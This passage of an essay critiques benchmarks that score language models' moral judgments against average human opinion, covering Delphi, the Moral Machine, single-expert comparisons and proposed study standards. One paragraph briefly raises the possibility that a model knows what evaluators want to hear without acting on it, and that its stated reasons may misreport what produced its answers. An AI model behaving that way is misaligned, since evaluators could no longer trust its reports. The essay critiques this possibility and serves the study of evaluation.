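Strimling and colleagues argue that participants' ratings reflect the norm they perceive. They cite research on pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that others accept it, as evidence that people try to infer what others think when they make social judgments. This research also creates a problem for their argument, because if participants report the norm they perceive, the average rating records what people believe others think, and that belief may be wrong. A model could then match the average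 perfectly by reproducing a common misunderstanding.

A blog post about the study, *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), takes nearly the opposite view, calling the test "rigged in favor of humans" because the right answers come from what people typically say. The test does favor people as a group, since their combined answer is the answer key, but it doesn't help a person who disagrees with the majority and answers honestly.

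The follow-up study gave people and models the same task, and the models still did better than the average person. The blog post points out that whether a model would act on its knowledge of norms is a separate question. It quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares ethics tests for models with the imperial examinations of ancient China. Candidates won promotion by writing convincing essays about Confucian ethics, which showed that they knew what the examiners wanted to hear but not that they followed those ethics themselves.

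Publicity can also change what a result seems to be about. Skorski and Landowska tested whether models could identify the moral values expressed in a text. Kozminski University's *Does AI have a "better conscience" than we do?* presents this as a question about conscience. The article also describes missed moral issues as the truly risky errors and false alarms as excessive sensitivity at worst. That ranking is a value judgment that favours the models, which missed fewer moral issues than people did but raised more false alarms.

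### One ethicist

The comparison between GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah covers only one person, as ImageNet's first human baseline did, so it can't show how a model compares with ethicists in general.

Ethicists probably differ in more ways than image annotators, who differ mainly in knowledge and effort when naming dog breeds. Two equally capable ethicists can give opposite advice. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, use the well-known example of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a bystander off a bridge into its path. Some utilitarians would recommend pushing the bystander because five deaths are worse than one. A follower of Kant would forbid it because it uses the bystander as a means to an end. The ratings an ethicist's advice receives therefore depend partly on whether readers share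 the ethicist's outlook, and a study with one ethicist can't separate this effect from the quality of the advice.

### Weighing an ox

If two annotators disagree about a terrier's breed, the breeder's records may settle the matter. Talat and colleagues argue that moral questions have no equivalent. Delphi's developers describe it in *Can machines learn morality?* (2021) as predicting people's ethical judgments of everyday situations. Delphi labeled "killing a bear" wrong, but labeled killing a bear to save your child okay.

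Talat and colleagues contrast this with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess came very close. An earlier version of their paper, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), identifies this as the contest Francis Galton described in 1907. The average guess was impressive because someone could check it by weighing the ox. No such measurement exists for moral questions, and Talat and colleagues call it a "category error" to treat the two alike.

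They also give examples of majorities they consider wrong. Most people in some parts of Europe hold prejudiced views about Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could inherit the prejudice. Nineteenth-century defences of slavery are another example. They quote John Stuart Mill's observation that a belief held universally in one age can seem absurd in the next. In their view, societies work out their ethics through debate, and a model built from existing judgments is "populism without democracy" because it relies on majority opinion but gives nobody a chance to argue back.

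These arguments are in some tension, because if moral questions have no correct answers, it is unclear in what sense a prejudiced majority is mistaken. The 2021 version states that the average judgment "is not inherently correct", while the 2022 version says more cautiously that it "may well be contested". Talat and colleagues could reply that people can give good reasons for opposing a prejudice without believing that any measurement would settle the dispute. That seems right, but then a high score on a moral benchmark wouldn't settle it.

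LaCroix and Luccioni reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Marking a model's moral answers right or wrong assumes that there are right answers, and therefore assumes moral realism, the view that a claim such as "murder is wrong" is true or false regardless of social convention. Some philosophers reject realism and hold that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false, or that all moral claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni take no side, but they object that benchmark developers assume realism without defending it and then use average opinion as a substitute for moral truth.

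Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which players choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. A car that made the same choices as the average player would only be agreeing with the players, but its manufacturer could advertise it as more ethical than a competitor's.

In the version published in 2025, LaCroix and Luccioni respond to the objection that a model might learn morality even if there are no moral facts, just as it can learn to recognise pictures of unicorns even though unicorns don't exist. They reply that the pictures are real, and that people largely agree on what counts as a unicorn. The moral equivalent would be data on social conventions. They concede that it may be possible to benchmark conventions, although these vary between societies. This concession covers much of what Strimling and colleagues did, since their stated goal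 was to predict average opinion in the United States.

LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that moral benchmarks would be impossible even if moral realism were true, because no test can cover every situation a system might meet. But the same argument would rule out driving tests and medical exams, which are informative even though they are incomplete. A moral test can also be useful without establishing which moral theory is right. Nearly every theory condemns torturing someone for fun, so a model that approved of it would fail by any plausible standard. Such tests can identify very bad judges, but a claim of superhuman judgment requires ranking good ones, which these tests can't do.

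### If the average is the right answer

There is a strong case for using consensus as the standard for some questions. Whether it is rude to sing on a bus depends largely on what other people think of it, and if they all stopped minding, it would stop being rude. A survey on such a question therefore measures the norm itself.

Consensus also has a political advantage, because AI systems serve people who disagree with one another and an average gives each of them equal weight. A developer who rejects the average has to replace it with a smaller group's judgment.

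The argument can extend to more serious moral questions. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023) describes Delphi as an attempt to implement the "decision procedure" of the philosopher John Rawls by training a model on crowdsourced judgments. Rawls began with the considered judgments of competent people, so crowdworkers' quick answers are a rough substitute. But a moral theory has to fit the judgments people are most confident about, because there is little else to test it against.

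If the population's average is the right answer, however, no model can do better than the whole population, whose combined answer has an error of zero by definition. A model can still beat individuals and small panels, whose answers are imperfect estimates of that average. It could even be closer to the population's average than the sample average that researchers use as the answer key. That sample average is typically off by 0.32 points, so even a perfect model would appear to have a typical error of 0.32 points.

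When opinion defines the right answer, "superhuman" can only mean that a model predicts what people think better than one person does, or better than a panel of a certain size. This limit doesn't apply to image recognition or forecasting, where the right answer doesn't depend on what the annotators or forecasters think. A model trained on careless annotators' labels can become more accurate than the annotators, and a forecasting bot can beat the combined forecast of every person in a tournament.

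### If the average can be wrong

Hardly anyone believes that people who opposed slavery in a society that accepted it were mistaken until enough of their neighbours agreed with them, yet this would follow if average opinion always defined the right answer. People who change their minds about a moral question usually think they have corrected a mistake, and reformers try to persuade others with reasons, which would be pointless if the existing majority were right by definition.

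If the average rating can be wrong, a model that matches it may have worse judgment than people who don't. Suppose people in a society rate the acceptability of a cruel practice at 7 out of 9 on average, but the right answer is 1. A dissenter who answers 2 is five points from the average and one point from the right answer. A model that answers 6.8 is 0.2 points from the average and 5.8 points from the right answer. The benchmark would rank the model above the dissenter, even though the dissenter is the better judge of this practice.

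In the panel calculation, a prejudice held by a whole society is a shared bias, which averaging over more raters cannot remove. A model without that prejudice would have better judgment than the society and would deserve to be called morally superhuman, but it would lose marks on a benchmark based on average opinion wherever the prejudice affected the average.

Average opinion is still useful evidence. The majority is probably about right on most everyday questions, and if a model's answers often differed from the majority's, the difference would need a good explanation. The evidence is weakest on questions where people have reason to suspect they share a prejudice.

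Some researchers look for a better standard in the reasons given for a judgment. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) took 500 moral questions from the ETHICS dataset and had three people answer each one. They treat the majority answer as a practical point of comparison, not as moral truth. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each gave that answer on 88 or 89% of questions.

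When asked whether an action was wrong, people and models also chose the principles behind their verdicts from a list of ten, including harm, honesty and keeping promises. The overlap between two sets of principles is the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Pairs compared | Average overlap in principles |
|---|---|
| Two people | 42% |
| A person and a model | 35% |
| Two of the three leading models | 69% |

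Machidon and colleagues conclude that raters can agree on verdicts but rely on different moral grounds. The evidence supports this, but people also differed widely from one another, so most of the difference between people and models may be ordinary disagreement. The figure of 35% also includes four smaller models. The high overlap between the leading models again suggests that consulting several of them adds less variety than consulting several people. Machidon and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

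Other researchers also look beyond verdicts. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) assesses four abilities involved in moral reasoning and reports that even some smaller models do well on them under suitable conditions. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which cites the category-error criticism, calls for examining arguments instead of isolated decisions. Someone still has to decide which arguments are good. But an argument gives evaluators more to check than a verdict alone, because people who disagree about a verdict can often agree that an argument contradicts itself or ignores an important fact.

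### What a sound claim would need

The evidence needed depends on what the researchers claim.

| Claim | People to compare with the model | Standard for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts average opinion better than a person does | individuals who also predict the average | the average view of other people |
| It predicts average opinion better than a group does | panels of increasing size | the average view of other people |
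| It gives advice as good as experts' | several experts with different outlooks | ratings by readers who don't know the source |
| It judges better than society does | society as a whole | something other than society's average view |

LaCroix and Luccioni propose that researchers specify which values a model matches and in what context. For the first norms study, the target would be the average rating that Americans hired online in January 2023 gave to 555 everyday scenarios. Describing the target this way, instead of as "social norms", would show readers whose opinions the model predicted.

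For the first two claims, people need the same instructions and scale as the model, some practice, and a reason to try hard. Researchers should leave each person's rating out of the average used to score that person, as Eriksson and colleagues did. They should report how large a panel must be to equal the model, and test panels from more than one group in case members of one group share a bias. The 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological tests already requires many of the relevant details about participants, and moral studies could adopt those rules with few changes.

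To support a claim about how models compare with experts, a study needs enough experts to show how much they differ. The experts should answer dilemmas that the models haven't seen in training, and should know that readers will compare their answers with the models' answers. Some of the readers should also be experts, because ordinary readers may prefer advice just because it is well written.

The claim that a model judges better than society is the hardest to support. Researchers would have to choose their standard before seeing the results, and explain why someone who disagrees with the model's verdicts should accept it. They would also have to include questions on which they believe the majority is wrong, because a model that always agrees with the majority can't show better judgment.
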